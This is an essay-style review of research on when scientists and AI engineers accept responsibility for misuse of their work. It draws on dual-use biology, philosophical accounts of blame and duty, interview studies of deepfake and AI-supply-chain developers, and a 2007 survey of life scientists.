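# What predicts whether researchers accept responsibility for misuse of their work

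## What it means to accept responsibility for misuse

Scientists and engineers regularly produce knowledge, materials and tools that others could use to cause harm. A technique for studying a virus may help someone who wants to spread one, and a program that finds security holes helps intruders as well as the people trying to keep them out. Only some researchers think it is their job to consider such uses and do something about them, and social scientists have tried to find out what distinguishes these researchers from the rest. Possible factors include their field, training, career position, workplace rules and beliefs about risk. The answer depends a good deal on what "accepting responsibility" means, because people use the phrase in several ways.

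### Dual use and misuse

Research is called *dual use* if it can serve both good and harmful ends. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) applies the term to anything that comes out of "peaceful and legitimate research" and that someone might appropriate for harmful purposes. A great deal of science fits this definition, so governments also use a narrower category, dual-use research of concern. US policy, as quoted in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025), has reserved that label for life-science work whose harmful application is reasonably foreseeable and which would need little or no modification to pose a significant threat.

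*Downstream misuse* is deliberate harmful use, by someone else, of knowledge, materials or tools that a researcher produced for a legitimate purpose. Because it is deliberate, it differs from an accident, which WHO defines as an unintended occurrence that results in harm, such as a laboratory infection. Biologists make a similar distinction between biosafety, which means keeping organisms from escaping, and biosecurity, which means keeping people from stealing or abusing them. In *Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists at one American university, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) add dual-use information risk, which is the chance that publishing a result makes it easier for a stranger to cause harm. This kind of misuse doesn't require breaking into a laboratory, and it is usually the main risk in computing, where research mostly produces text and code.

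Four events since the 1990s did much to shape the long-standing worry about misuse of research. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose member states renounce chemical weapons and accept inspections of their chemical industries, took effect in 1997. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. Scientists and policymakers paid more attention to malicious use of biology after that year's terrorist attacks, according to the news report *Survey samples life scientists' views* (2009). In 2012 two teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, published papers on bird flu viruses that they had altered to spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board had first asked them to leave out key details but then relented.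 In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, but at first held back the full version for fear of misuse, releasing larger models in stages between February and November.

### A voice-cloning model

Suppose a doctoral student builds a model that imitates a person's voice from a minute of recorded speech. She means it for patients who are losing the ability to talk. She puts the paper, the code and the trained model online, as people in her field expect. Some months later, a gang uses the model to call pensioners in their grandchildren's voices and ask for money.

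*Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) sorts the field's ethical problems into research integrity (whether the findings are reliable), harms of the research process, and downstream consequences. The fraud is a downstream consequence, not research misconduct in the usual sense. If the student had made up her test results, she would have violated research integrity. If she had recorded volunteers without their consent, she would have caused harm in the research process, and if she had left their recordings on an open server by mistake, that would have been an accident. A patient's disappointment that the model cannot handle their accent is also a downstream consequence, but nobody has misused anything in that case.

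These distinctions matter in practice because a safeguard against one problem may do nothing about another. An ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board) protects the people whom researchers study. It could check the student's consent forms closely without asking who will be able to download the model. Ashurst and colleagues point out that the remedies can also conflict, because methods that protect the privacy of research subjects may enable work that later invades other people's privacy.

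### Cause, blame and duty

The student clearly played a part in causing the fraud, since the gang used her model to commit it. But the philosopher Heather Douglas, in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), distinguishes playing a causal part in a harm from deserving blame for it. Blame requires both a causal connection and something more. People are responsible for what they intend and, to some extent, for side effects. For side effects, Douglas borrows two terms from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A person is reckless if she knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, and negligent if she creates one unknowingly but ought to have known. Douglas's example is someone who burns brush off a field in a dry summer and unintentionally burns down the neighbour's barn. He is negligent if it never occurred to him that the fire could spread, and reckless if he saw the danger and carried on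 anyway.

On this account, a student who had read about voice fraud and still posted her model without safeguards was reckless unless the benefit to patients justified the risk. Douglas asks scientists to weigh benefits against harms, and a student who does so carefully may decide to publish. A student who never thought about fraud was negligent if a reasonable person in her position would have. Douglas suspects that this test is easier to apply to scientists than to ordinary citizens, because scientists belong to close-knit communities that constantly discuss the implications of their work. For example, the student could hardly claim that fraud was unforeseeable if half the papers in her bibliography mention impersonation.

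People are blamed for harm after it happens, but the duty to consider misuse applies beforehand. If the student had this duty, she had it the day before the release, and would have had it even if no criminal had ever found her model. A more careful student might have asked colleagues about fraud, made the model mark its output as synthetic and given access only to clinics, and still have seen a copy leak to the gang. She would have helped to cause the harm, but she would have done her duty and deserved little blame. So if a survey uses the word "responsibility" without specifying which kind, respondents may be answering different questions. A researcher can consistently refuse the blame for a stranger's crime and accept a duty to think about it in advance.

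Douglas's own examples fit misuse less well than her principle does. She cites the physicist Hans Bethe, who checked before the first atomic test that the explosion could not set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, and the biologists who raised concerns about recombinant DNA, which led to the Asilomar conference. In both cases the scientists worried about what an experiment might do by itself, without anyone hostile using the result. Her principle, that scientists should think about any knowledge that could lead to both good and harm, does cover the voice-cloning model. But unlike the brush fire, that case involves the gang's free choice, which researchers use as one argument for declining responsibility.

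### General duties, role duties and job descriptions

Douglas distinguishes the general responsibilities that everyone has as a moral agent from the role responsibilities that come with a position. Roles mostly add duties, as when a parent owes special care to a child while keeping every general duty. Occasionally a role removes a duty, so a defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, although another citizen should. That exemption is tolerable only because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering crime.

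Scientists' role responsibilities include honest reporting, answering valid criticism, reviewing colleagues' papers and training students. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that nothing should handicap the search for knowledge. Douglas attributes to him and others the view that this frees scientists from worrying about consequences outside science. She rejects that view for two reasons. First, knowledge does not outrank everything else, since no parent would hand over a child for chemical testing, however informative the results. Second, science has no equivalent of the prosecutor, who takes on duties that a defence lawyer can set aside. Anyone who took over scientists' duty to consider consequences would have to follow the project at every stage, understand it as well as the scientists do, and have the authority to change it. Scientists who want to hand over this duty must therefore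 give up most of their autonomy.

Other writers see a less stark choice because responsibility can be shared. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* (2025) argues that the work should be split because scientists are prone to bias when they weigh the risks of their own projects, and other assessors would do it better. Politi (2024), in *The collective responsibilities of science*, would assign the duties to research groups, whose members can take on different parts of them. On either view, the student still has some responsibility, but she doesn't have to do all of the thinking alone.

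Some researchers distinguish between their general duties and the duties of their role. Samuel (2024), in *Responsibility for the Environmental Impact of Data-Intensive Research*, interviewed 26 British health researchers about the energy and materials that their computing consumes. All of them accepted some general responsibility for the environment, but five did not think it extended to their research. The study concerns pollution rather than misuse, and Samuel notes that people who agree to such an interview probably care about the subject already, so the proportion means little. Still, the five show that a person can sincerely hold a moral view without applying it to their research.

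Responsibility can also be *official* or *unofficial*. A duty is official if it is written into a person's job, and unofficial if she feels it without its being written down. Greene and colleagues included a statement for each kind in their survey of life scientists: that considering a given risk was explicitly the respondent's responsibility "as part of my job description", and that it was so "unofficially". This distinction is separate from the one between general and role duties, because an employer can write a general duty into a contract, and many role duties, such as peer review, are in nobody's contract. The voice-cloning student's university probably has rules for her on data protection and consent. If it has none on misuse, any duty she feels about fraud is unofficial, and she decides whether to act on it.

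### Four levels of acceptance

Surveys and commentaries often run together four things that a researcher might accept. For the student they would be:

1. She knows that people could use voice cloning for fraud.
2. She agrees that researchers in general ought to consider the misuse of what they publish.
3. She agrees that she ought to consider the misuse of this model.
4. She does something about it, such as raising the matter with her supervisor, restricting access, or delaying the release.

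A person can stop at any of these, or get only partway through the first. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) warns that many researchers may not fully recognise when their own work has dual-use potential. The student might have read about voice fraud and still think of her model as a medical aid, which is what she built.

Measuring the later gaps requires separate questions. Greene and colleagues asked how often a typical scientist in the respondent's community should consider a risk, and then how often the respondent considered it, with the same answer options from "never or almost never" to "daily". Most participants reported considering risks less often than they thought a typical scientist should. This design is better than a plain question about duty, because agreeing with a duty is easy and survey respondents tend to give answers that make them look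 good (social desirability bias). It still relies on people's own reports of what they do.

People do not always reach these levels in order. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports on discussions with more than 40 Swiss life scientists. Most accepted a responsibility to society beyond what the law requires, although their awareness of misuse was limited and few routinely considered it.

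The fourth level needs some care too, because doing something is not the same as doing something useful. When the committee behind the National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) found that some American life scientists had changed their research out of concern about misuse, it welcomed this as a possible sign of responsibility. It also worried that some were overreacting, for instance by breaking off collaborations or keeping foreigners out of their laboratories. (Few of the scientists whom the survey approached replied, so the committee treated its findings as hypotheses.)

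### Norm activation

There is a psychological reason to expect that some people who reach one level will not reach the next. In the 1970s, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz tried to explain why people with the same moral views do not all help when somebody needs them. In his account, known as *norm activation*, a person first notices that others will suffer if she does nothing, then ascribes some of the responsibility for that to herself. She then feels a personal norm, an obligation to do some particular thing, and expects to feel guilty if she doesn't. Finally, she acts, unless she persuades herself that the obligation does not apply. Oster (1991), in *The Effects of Personal Norms and Responsibility Denial on Volunteering to Help*, lists some of the usual grounds for denying it: job requirements, outside pressure, illness and provocation.

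The student may stop short of acting at any step. She may never picture the pensioner on the telephone. She may picture him but decide that he is the police's responsibility. She may accept a share of the responsibility but feel only a vague unease, not an obligation to restrict access or do anything else in particular. Or she may feel that obligation but set it aside because her supervisor wants the code online before the conference.

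Schwartz tested part of this in *Normative explanations of helping behavior* (1973). He used a postal questionnaire to measure how obliged people felt to donate bone marrow to a stranger, and how readily they accepted or denied responsibility in general. Three months later, 132 women received an appeal from an apparently unconnected source to join a pool of donors. A stronger sense of obligation went with more volunteering, but only among women who tended to accept responsibility rather than deny it.

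*Morality and Prosocial Behavior* (De Groot and Steg, 2009) compared two ways psychologists have read the model across five studies. In the first, awareness leads to responsibility, which leads to obligation and then to action. In the second, people already have the obligation, and awareness and responsibility determine whether they act on it. The bone-marrow result seems to fit the second reading, but the five studies mostly favoured the first. If the first is right, anyone who wants to change behaviour has to start with awareness, whereas if the second is right, it may be enough to work on responsibility.

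In their first study, of about 110 people in the Dutch city of Groningen, awareness of energy problems correlated with a sense of responsibility at 0.41, responsibility with felt obligation at 0.57, and obligation with support for energy-saving policies at 0.54 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). In a strict chain, where each factor is linked to later ones only through the next, the correlation between awareness and support would be the product of these three, about 0.13. Awareness would therefore predict support only very weakly, even though each individual link is moderately strong.

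This evidence is only suggestive for researchers, because the studies concern marrow donors, householders and drivers, and none of them asked scientists about misuse. The results also don't all agree. In Oster's experiment, personal norms predicted who volunteered, as Schwartz would expect, but the tendency to deny responsibility was not significantly related to helping. *Explaining prosocial intentions* (2010) adds a further condition, that people feel some control over the problem. That fits Samuel's interviews, in which researchers who accepted responsibility for their energy use often could not act on it because their institutions ran the computers.

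### Predictors and causes

Schwartz (1977), in *Normative influences on altruism*, conceded that research on his model had shown only associations between norms and behaviour, though he argued that these were partly causal. Most research on scientists and misuse calls for the same caution, so a *predictor* here means a factor associated with higher or lower acceptance of responsibility, whether or not it causes that acceptance.

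Ethics courses show how easily prediction can be confused with causation. Suppose that 100 of 200 doctoral students already accept a duty to consider misuse. Their university offers an optional ethics course, and 60 of those 100 sign up because the subject interests them, along with 20 of the others. The course changes nobody's mind. A survey at the end of the year will still find that 60 of the 80 students who took the course accept the duty (75 per cent), compared with 40 of the 120 who did not take it (33 per cent). Taking the course strongly predicts accepting the duty, even though the course had no effect. A survey before enrolment would have found the same gap, and assigning places at random would probably have prevented it.

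## The reasons researchers give for declining responsibility

Researchers interviewed about misuse tend to agree that someone should think about it, and they rarely call it unimportant, but they then explain why the responsibility isn't theirs. Some of their reasons are decent arguments, while others rest on false claims.

### Twenty computer scientists

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities about the unintended consequences of their research. Half were professors and half were doctoral students or postdocs. Nine worked mainly in AI. Unintended consequences include misuse, but also programs that offend their users or work badly for some of them. To keep participants from feeling accused, the interviewers began by saying that the topic was fairly new to computer science.

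All 20 said that researchers have a responsibility to consider such consequences throughout a project, but none did so unless a grant application, ethics form or conference required it. Otherwise they dealt with problems as they arose. Ten said they spent too little time considering consequences, and four said they spent none. Yet 18 had seen their own work have effects they hadn't intended. One changed her research topic after reading comments about it on Reddit. Another put a demonstration online, expecting few visitors, and spent nights repairing it after the public entered more than a million inputs that made it fail.

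Some of their reasons were practical. They knew of no accepted method for the task, and the pressure to publish left little time. But Do and colleagues also describe four ways participants deflected responsibility, mostly without meaning to. They left the matter to other people, trusted the ethics board to catch problems, assumed good motives would limit the harm, or doubted their work would have much effect. One doctoral student reasoned that anyone wanting to mass-produce fake news would probably use somebody else's model. Many participants thought their research was too preliminary to worry about, but none could say at what stage they should start to worry.

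### Seven arguments

Interviewees seldom set out their reasons formally. Written as premises and conclusions, seven of them look roughly like this:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Society decides | Scientists produce knowledge. Governments and voters decide how people may use it. | Dealing with misuse is their job, not the scientist's. |
| Nobody can foresee it | People have a duty to consider only what they can foresee. Nobody can foresee how others will misuse research. | Researchers have no duty to consider misuse. |
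| Someone else would publish it | People are responsible only for the difference they make. If this researcher held back, another would publish the same thing. | Publishing does not make her responsible for the misuse. |
| A free agent did the harm | The misuser chose freely. Responsibility for a free choice rests with the person who makes it. | The researcher is not responsible. |
| My intentions are good | People answer for what they intend. The researcher intends to help. | She need not worry about harm. |
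| The ethics board approved it | The board checks research for ethical problems. It found none. | There is nothing left to consider. |
| I can't control it after release | Nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Nobody can control released work. | The researcher has no duty concerning what others do with it. |

Some of these concern blame after the event and others concern duty beforehand, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

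### Leaving it to society

Two of the computer scientists described colleagues who do their research and leave its social effects to policymakers or anyone else who will take them on, but neither claimed to share this view. Åm, Solbu and Sørensen (2020), in *The imagined scientist of science governance*, found a more developed version of it in interviews with 37 biotechnologists and nanotechnologists in Norway. They compared the interviews with documents from the Research Council of Norway, the country's main research funder, which requires applicants in these fields to explain how they will anticipate and reflect on the effects of their work.

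The Council, which funds research, and the scientists had different pictures of the typical scientist, which Åm and colleagues call the *imagined scientist*. The Council pictured someone who has the power to change society but doesn't understand it well enough. The scientists pictured someone thoughtful and well-meaning who follows the rules but has little control over how the research is used. One DNA researcher said that most of society's problems were political and practical, and had more to do with equality and the distribution of resources than with research. Synthetic biologists said that more powerful people could always abuse their results. Åm and colleagues do not judge which picture is more accurate, and they combined quite varied interviews to produce the scientists' version.

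Leaving misuse to society is difficult because governments can act only on what they know, and the researcher usually knows first. Douglas argues that it would also take away most of scientists' autonomy. Defenders of the argument can reply that a scientist who suppresses a result is making a decision for everyone without having been elected to do so. That is a good reason for her not to decide alone, but she could still tell someone who has the authority to decide.

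Kuhlau and colleagues (2008), in *Taking Due Care*, an ethical analysis of dual-use research, divide the work similarly. They think it unreasonable to expect life scientists to prevent bioterrorism, but reasonable to expect them to consider the harmful implications of their own research, protect dangerous materials and sensitive knowledge, and report worrying activities. The Norwegian DNA researcher might well have agreed, since he admired the Asilomar conference because scientists themselves had called a halt while they investigated the risks.

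### What a researcher can foresee

One of the computer scientists, who works on language, said it was extremely difficult to predict what could go wrong before seeing a product in use. In Norway, the interviewers asked a nanotechnologist about implants that might enhance mental abilities. He thought his project was too far from any application for such speculation to make sense. Yet he believed the project would contribute to medical progress, so he was willing to consider its distant benefits but not its distant harms.

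The argument depends on foresight being all or nothing. The doctoral student with the voice-cloning model cannot know who will use it to defraud whom, but she can know that people commit fraud over the telephone and that a familiar voice would help them. Douglas's test for negligence requires only that. In *The Responsible Scientist* (2008), the philosopher John Forge similarly holds scientists responsible for what they should have foreseen as well as for what they intended or did foresee, so ignorance excuses only those who had no good reason to find out more.

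Expecting specialists to foresee misuse may be asking a lot, because they can get it wrong too. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, argue that policymakers had misjudged the danger from synthetic biology by assuming that a terrorist could just read a paper and follow it. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by working alongside others and cannot fully write down. Weapons programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq also had to get different teams to cooperate at every stage, from research to large-scale production. A biologist who foresees a lone terrorist making a virus from her methods section may therefore be predicting something that could not happen.

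That reply is weaker for software. The gang doesn't have to learn how the student trained her model, because the trained model already contains most of what she knew. The barrier in biology may not be permanent, since synthetic biologists say they want to make biology easier to engineer, and some analysts cited by Marris and colleagues expect this to reduce the need for tacit knowledge. If forecasts of misuse are unreliable, researchers have a reason to ask someone who knows more about criminals or weapons, but that doesn't justify no longer looking for possible misuse.

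### Someone else would publish it

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, interviewed 11 people involved in a free program for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's face with another's. They picked the project because its leaders had publicly opposed unethical uses, including pornography made without the subject's consent. But many participants thought that abandoning it would change nothing, because the original algorithm was already in circulation and rival programs did the same job. One said, "this genie's out of the bottle". A project leader said that the people who had probably used the program to try to influence an election would otherwise have used another app.

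Some researchers decline responsibility on the grounds that someone else would have done the same work anyway, and sometimes this is true. Early in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris to withhold its measurements of the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits, because they could help show whether a bomb was possible. The team answered that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported similar work. Szilard could check that claim. More often the rival is hypothetical, and then it matters how much later the rival would have done the work.

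Suppose that a free voice-cloning model lets gangs steal £10 million a year, and that banks will have a reliable defence in five years. If the student releases her model today, the gangs steal £50 million. If she holds back and another group releases a similar model a year from now, they steal £40 million. Her release brings the misuse forward by a year and adds £10 million, a fifth of the total. The rival group makes her contribution much smaller, but it would be zero only if they would have published on the same day.

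The student also can't be certain that the rival exists. If there is an even chance that nobody else will release such a model before the defence is ready, losses average £20 million if she holds back, and releasing the model adds £30 million. But the banks may start work on the defence only when the fraud begins, and then need five years. In that case the gangs get five years whoever publishes, and her release only changes when those years start. The argument that someone else would do it is then nearly right, at least about total losses.

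A small share of a large harm can still be large. If a biological result creates a 1 per cent chance each year, over the next 30 years, of a pandemic that kills a million people, the chance of at least one such pandemic is about 26 per cent. Publishing a year later would lower that chance by only three-quarters of a percentage point, but it would prevent about 7,500 deaths on average.

The argument also reduces the benefits a researcher can claim credit for. If another group would have released the voice model a year later, the student gave patients only one extra year of use. A researcher who counts only one year of fraud but every future patient is applying the argument inconsistently.

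Some philosophers doubt that a choice should be judged only by the difference it makes. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could take a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will get it. If only that difference mattered, George should plainly accept, but Williams thought people also have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. There is also a collective problem when every laboratory publishes because it expects the others to. Each may be right, and together they produce a result none of them wanted. But a laboratory that notices this still can't stop the others by holding back alone.

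### The misuser's free choice

A contributor to the deepfake program compared it to art supplies, saying "you can't blame the paint manufacturer" for an offensive picture. Others mentioned Photoshop. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), and one compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to produce gun barrels. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) had already described developers who wanted to prevent harm but ultimately placed the main responsibility on their users.

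But a researcher can still be responsible when the misuser is too. If a shopkeeper sells petrol to a man who has just said he will burn down his neighbour's house, the man is guilty of arson and the shopkeeper is reckless. Douglas's definition of recklessness covers the shopkeeper because other people's predictable choices are part of the risk. Although the gang that used the student's model chose freely, its choice was hardly surprising.

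The shopkeeper, of course, knew what this particular customer had in mind. Paint manufacturers do not, and if makers had to answer for every misuse of their products, nobody could sell a kitchen knife. So a good deal depends on how common and serious the misuse is, and on how much the product adds to what the misuser could do anyway. Offensive painting is rare, mostly harmless and possible with a pencil. Deepfakes compare badly. A count from 2019 that Widder and colleagues cite found that 96 per cent of those online were pornography made without consent. (The count covered videos from every source, so it doesn't reveal what people did with this particular program.)

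Some participants also undermined the claim that the program was only a tool. One thought built-in restrictions would stop many people from using it to make pornography, because those people just wanted the end result and lacked the skill to remove a restriction. If that is right, the program's designers have some influence over how often people misuse it.

### Good intentions and ethics approval

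A professor of security and AI told Do and colleagues that his research, which aimed at social good, was very different from technologies that had caused problems. A professor of language processing said her work was meant to reduce an existing problem, so it made little sense for her to worry about negative consequences. One of the Norwegians said there was "nothing problematic" about what he was doing.

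Good intentions, however, don't distinguish safe research from dangerous research, because the researchers doing either have them. Downstream misuse is, by definition, misuse of work that was done for a legitimate purpose. Intentions do matter when other people assign blame, and a project designed to help patients has real benefits to weigh against its risks, but someone still has to work out what those risks are.

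Researchers who trust the ethics board to deal with misuse usually do so because they are mistaken about what it reviews. One doctoral student thought that the board eliminated most of the foreseeable negative effects. Other participants knew that this was not the board's job, and under US rules boards should not consider wider effects on society. The mistake is understandable, since nobody can check everything and it is often sensible to rely on specialist reviewers. If a board did examine misuse, its approval would give a researcher some grounds for declining responsibility, provided she had told the board what she knew.

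### Control after release

The leaders of the deepfake project said they could not control what people did with it. They distributed it under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use, copy and alter a program for any purpose. If they added a filter against pornography, somebody could remove it. One leader feared that a filter would make things worse, because users would move to an unfiltered copy whose community had no ethical rules.

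That fear may be justified, but the leaders had more control than they suggested. Widder and colleagues point out that one leader who complained about the licence had helped choose it. The leaders also refused technical help to people who wanted to make pornography and banned some who asked. Yet one leader admitted that he sometimes learned of pornographic uses from the program's crash reports and did nothing, because he wanted to use the reports to improve the software.

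Even Dent (2018), who wants researchers to accept more responsibility, concedes in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers* that they can't do much about a person who is determined to misuse their work. But a small obstacle may put off less determined people. And if nobody can recall a model once it is public, the researcher has more reason to think about misuse before releasing it.

### Responsibility in a chain of components

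Most AI engineers do not build whole systems. A camera system that detects intruders at a power plant might start as an academic paper, become a trained model in a free software library, and reach the plant through a firm that fits it to the existing equipment. Widder and Nafus studied how this modular way of working affects engineers' sense of responsibility. Their participants readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but almost always thought that someone else in the supply chain should deal with it.

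A researcher who had developed a general method for improving machine-learning models said its uses were potentially endless and saw no dangers beyond those of machine learning in general. An engineer who built translation software from existing components thought the client who deployed it had final responsibility. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". Another participant said nobody had given him time in his working week to think about responsible AI.

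Each of their reasons has some merit. The inventor of a method cannot know every use, and the firm that installs it may be unable to change how it works. But together their answers leave nobody responsible for some harms, and even those who worked closest to the final use said someone else was responsible.

The interviews also suggest what can interrupt engineers' habit of declining responsibility. When a client asked one engineer's team for "object tracking", she looked through the videos it had sent and saw garment workers who started at six in the morning and finished at nine at night. She realised that the system would record their breaks as idleness, and her team gave the project low priority until the client went away. Another participant found it hard to disown the military uses of AI when people he knew asked what he did for a living. Widder and Nafus found participants partly through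 their own contacts, all but one were men, and the harms they discussed went well beyond misuse. The study therefore shows how engineers reason, but not how many reason this way.

### Interviews published in 2025 and 2026

These interviews all describe AI work from about 2022 or earlier. More recent publications report much the same attitudes, although their fieldwork isn't very recent either. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed one technology organisation between April and November 2023 as it tried to interest its data scientists in responsible AI ("RAI"). In the project meetings the researchers attended, RAI came up once, in passing. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if someone made her. This is close to the doubt about impact that Do and colleagues heard from academics, namely that harm happens, but with other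 people's models.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 from 2021 and 27 from 2023. It lists working out who is responsible for AI's effects on society as one of four basic difficulties people face in making sense of the technology. Some of those who decline responsibility may therefore be confused about where it lies rather than refusing it.

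The idea that responsibility gets lost between companies has become common. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the supply chain. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists conditions that prevent accountability, including the dilution of responsibility among many roles and the habit of presenting AI as inevitable. But *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still supports the idea by citing Widder and Nafus's interviews, which are at least four years old.

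### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term *moral disengagement* for the ways people exempt their own conduct from standards they hold. He thought most people behave well partly because they expect to feel bad about themselves if they don't, and that they can do harm without giving up their standards if they find a way to prevent that feeling. He listed eight ways: citing a higher purpose, giving the conduct a harmless name, comparing it with something worse, shifting responsibility to an authority, spreading it over a group, playing down the consequences, blaming the victims, and regarding them as less than human.

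In a 1975 experiment by Bandura, Underwood and Fromson, volunteers chose the strength of electric shocks they believed other people would receive. Those who thought the shock would be the average of several people's choices picked stronger ones than those who thought their choice alone would determine it.

Items from Bandura's list are easy to find in the interviews. Relying on the ethics board shifts responsibility to an authority, and the modular supply chain spreads it over a group. Some deepfake artists had started to call their work "synthetic media" to escape the stigma. Widder and Nafus noticed that engineers often switched to the passive voice when describing decisions they could have made differently, such as which data to use.

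But none of these studies measured moral disengagement, and it is easy to match quotations to a list of eight mechanisms. A person who isn't responsible for something will also point to whoever is, and will also feel no guilt. Calling this disengagement assumes that she is responsible, which is what she disputes. Widder and Nafus thought that the translation engineer was stating what he took to be facts, not trying to excuse himself.

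### Telling an argument from an excuse

A researcher with a selfish motive can still give a sound argument, so its premises need checking whatever the motive. Someone who says that a rival would publish the same result should be able to say roughly who and when, and someone who relies on the ethics board can find out in a few minutes what it reviews. A researcher who has never checked such a premise is probably giving an excuse, though perhaps an innocent one.

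Nahar and colleagues provide some evidence that people often haven't looked for possible harms. They gave 29 practitioners stories about harm from AI systems. Some read surprising, specific stories relevant to their own work, while others read blander ones. Those who read the surprising stories spent about ten times as long identifying possible harms and found more kinds of harm. If one vivid story is enough to get people searching, their earlier confidence that nothing could go wrong probably didn't come from searching. However, the stories were mostly about accidents and unfairness, and the experiment measured effort during a single exercise, not later conduct.

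For cases in which a researcher has looked for possible misuse, Kuhlau and colleagues offer five conditions for a duty to prevent harm. Preventing the harm must be within her professional responsibility and ability. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable and must outweigh the benefits of the work, and there must be nobody else who could prevent it more easily. A researcher who can show that one of these conditions fails has a real argument for declining responsibility.

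The voice-cloning student would struggle to show that she could not have foreseen fraud or restricted access. She might have a better case that the benefits outweigh the harms, if the model helps many patients and adds little to what gangs can already do. Her best argument is probably that banks and telephone companies could prevent the harm more easily, since they may be able to stop far more fraud than she can. Even if that relieved her of the main responsibility for fighting fraud, she would still have to decide who may download the model, because nobody else can do that as easily before the release.

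## How many researchers accept responsibility, and how many act on it

Three surveys give rough numbers for how many researchers accept responsibility for misuse, which interviews cannot provide. One covered American life scientists in 2007, another life scientists at a single American university in early 2022, and the third language-technology researchers a few months later. In each, most respondents agreed with some statement of a duty concerning misuse. The two surveys of life scientists also asked what respondents did, and far fewer reported doing much. Both proportions depend a good deal on the exact question asked.

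### American life scientists in 2007

Between August and October 2007, the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, emailed a questionnaire to 10,000 life scientists. No complete list of American life scientists exists, according to the National Research Council's *Approach*, the methods chapter of the National Academies' book on the survey. The organisers therefore drew their sample from the 24,194 life scientists in the AAAS who had given it an email address. After six reminders, 1,954 people had answered at least some of the 35 questions, and 1,570 (about 16 per cent of the sample) had finished. Most were academics, and on average they had earned their highest degree 23 years earlier.

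Respondents read that research is sometimes called dual use if scientists intend it only for good but others could misapply it for bioterrorism. The National Academies' *Final Questionnaire* reproduces the statements they then considered. Eighty-seven per cent agreed that principal investigators, the scientists who lead research projects, "should be responsible for the initial evaluation" of their work's dual-use potential. Eighty-six per cent thought principal investigators should train their staff and students about dual use.

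These answers concern researchers in general, so a respondent could agree without having thought about misuse of her own work, and a junior scientist could agree but leave the matter to her boss.

### How the wording changes the answer

Much the same people answered all the questions in 2007, so differences between their answers mostly reflect the questions. The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations* chapter lists support for 18 measures, including these eight:

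| Proposal | Support (%) |
|---|---|
| Principal investigators should make the first assessment of their work's dual-use potential | 87 |
| Professional societies should have codes of conduct for dual-use research | 82 |
| Scientists should formally assure their institution that they are assessing their work | 67 |
| Funders should make applicants attest that they have considered dual use | 60 |
| Institutions should provide compulsory training | 55 |
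| Scientists should take an oath to guard against misuse | 38 |
| Dual-use research needs greater federal oversight | 26 |
| Publication of findings should be restricted according to their dual-use potential | 21 |

Of these scientists, 87 per cent supported an assessment, 67 per cent a formal assurance and 38 per cent an oath to guard against misuse. All three proposals ask scientists to take responsibility for their own research, but each is more formal than the last. The share reported as accepting responsibility for misuse therefore depends on which proposal is used to measure it.

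Some people may have supported codes of conduct for dual-use research without much thought. Although 82 per cent wanted professional societies to have them, 66 per cent didn't know whether any society they belonged to did. When the organisers asked which societies had codes, 85 people listed the AAAS, which had no code of conduct for its members.

The committee in charge of the survey concluded that respondents preferred self-governance to government regulation. This was true on average, but people who supported one were not noticeably more likely to oppose the other. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* chapter gives a correlation of only 0.03 between wanting investigators to assess their own work and wanting more federal oversight, partly because nearly everyone agreed with the first. People who wanted more federal oversight also tended to want universities to review grant proposals,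 with a correlation of 0.38.

According to the National Academies' *Additional Data and Analysis*, 60 per cent of scientists who considered their own work dual use opposed an increase in federal oversight, compared with 46 per cent of other researchers. Support was almost the same in both groups, at 24 and 25 per cent. The scientists with dual-use projects were less often neutral, perhaps because they had more reason to have an opinion.

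Researchers can also accept responsibility to keep regulators out. One respondent warned that if scientists failed to regulate themselves and something bad happened, "the government is going to forcibly do it". Someone who thinks this may take the duty seriously, but he would have a reason to endorse it even if he didn't.

### Scientists who changed their research

The organisers also asked whether respondents had changed how they conducted or managed research because of concerns that others might misuse it for bioterrorism. Of the 1,744 who answered, 260 (15 per cent) said yes. The most common change was to talk less about their research, which 156 people reported. Seventy-two had decided against working with particular people, 69 had dropped a project or experiment, 38 had modified a manuscript, and 24 had decided against submitting one.

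Most of the committee had expected fewer American life scientists to have taken such action, as had attendees at a 2008 biosecurity conference in Budapest. When 59 attendees, mostly life scientists, guessed the number by a show of hands, 43 guessed fewer than ten.

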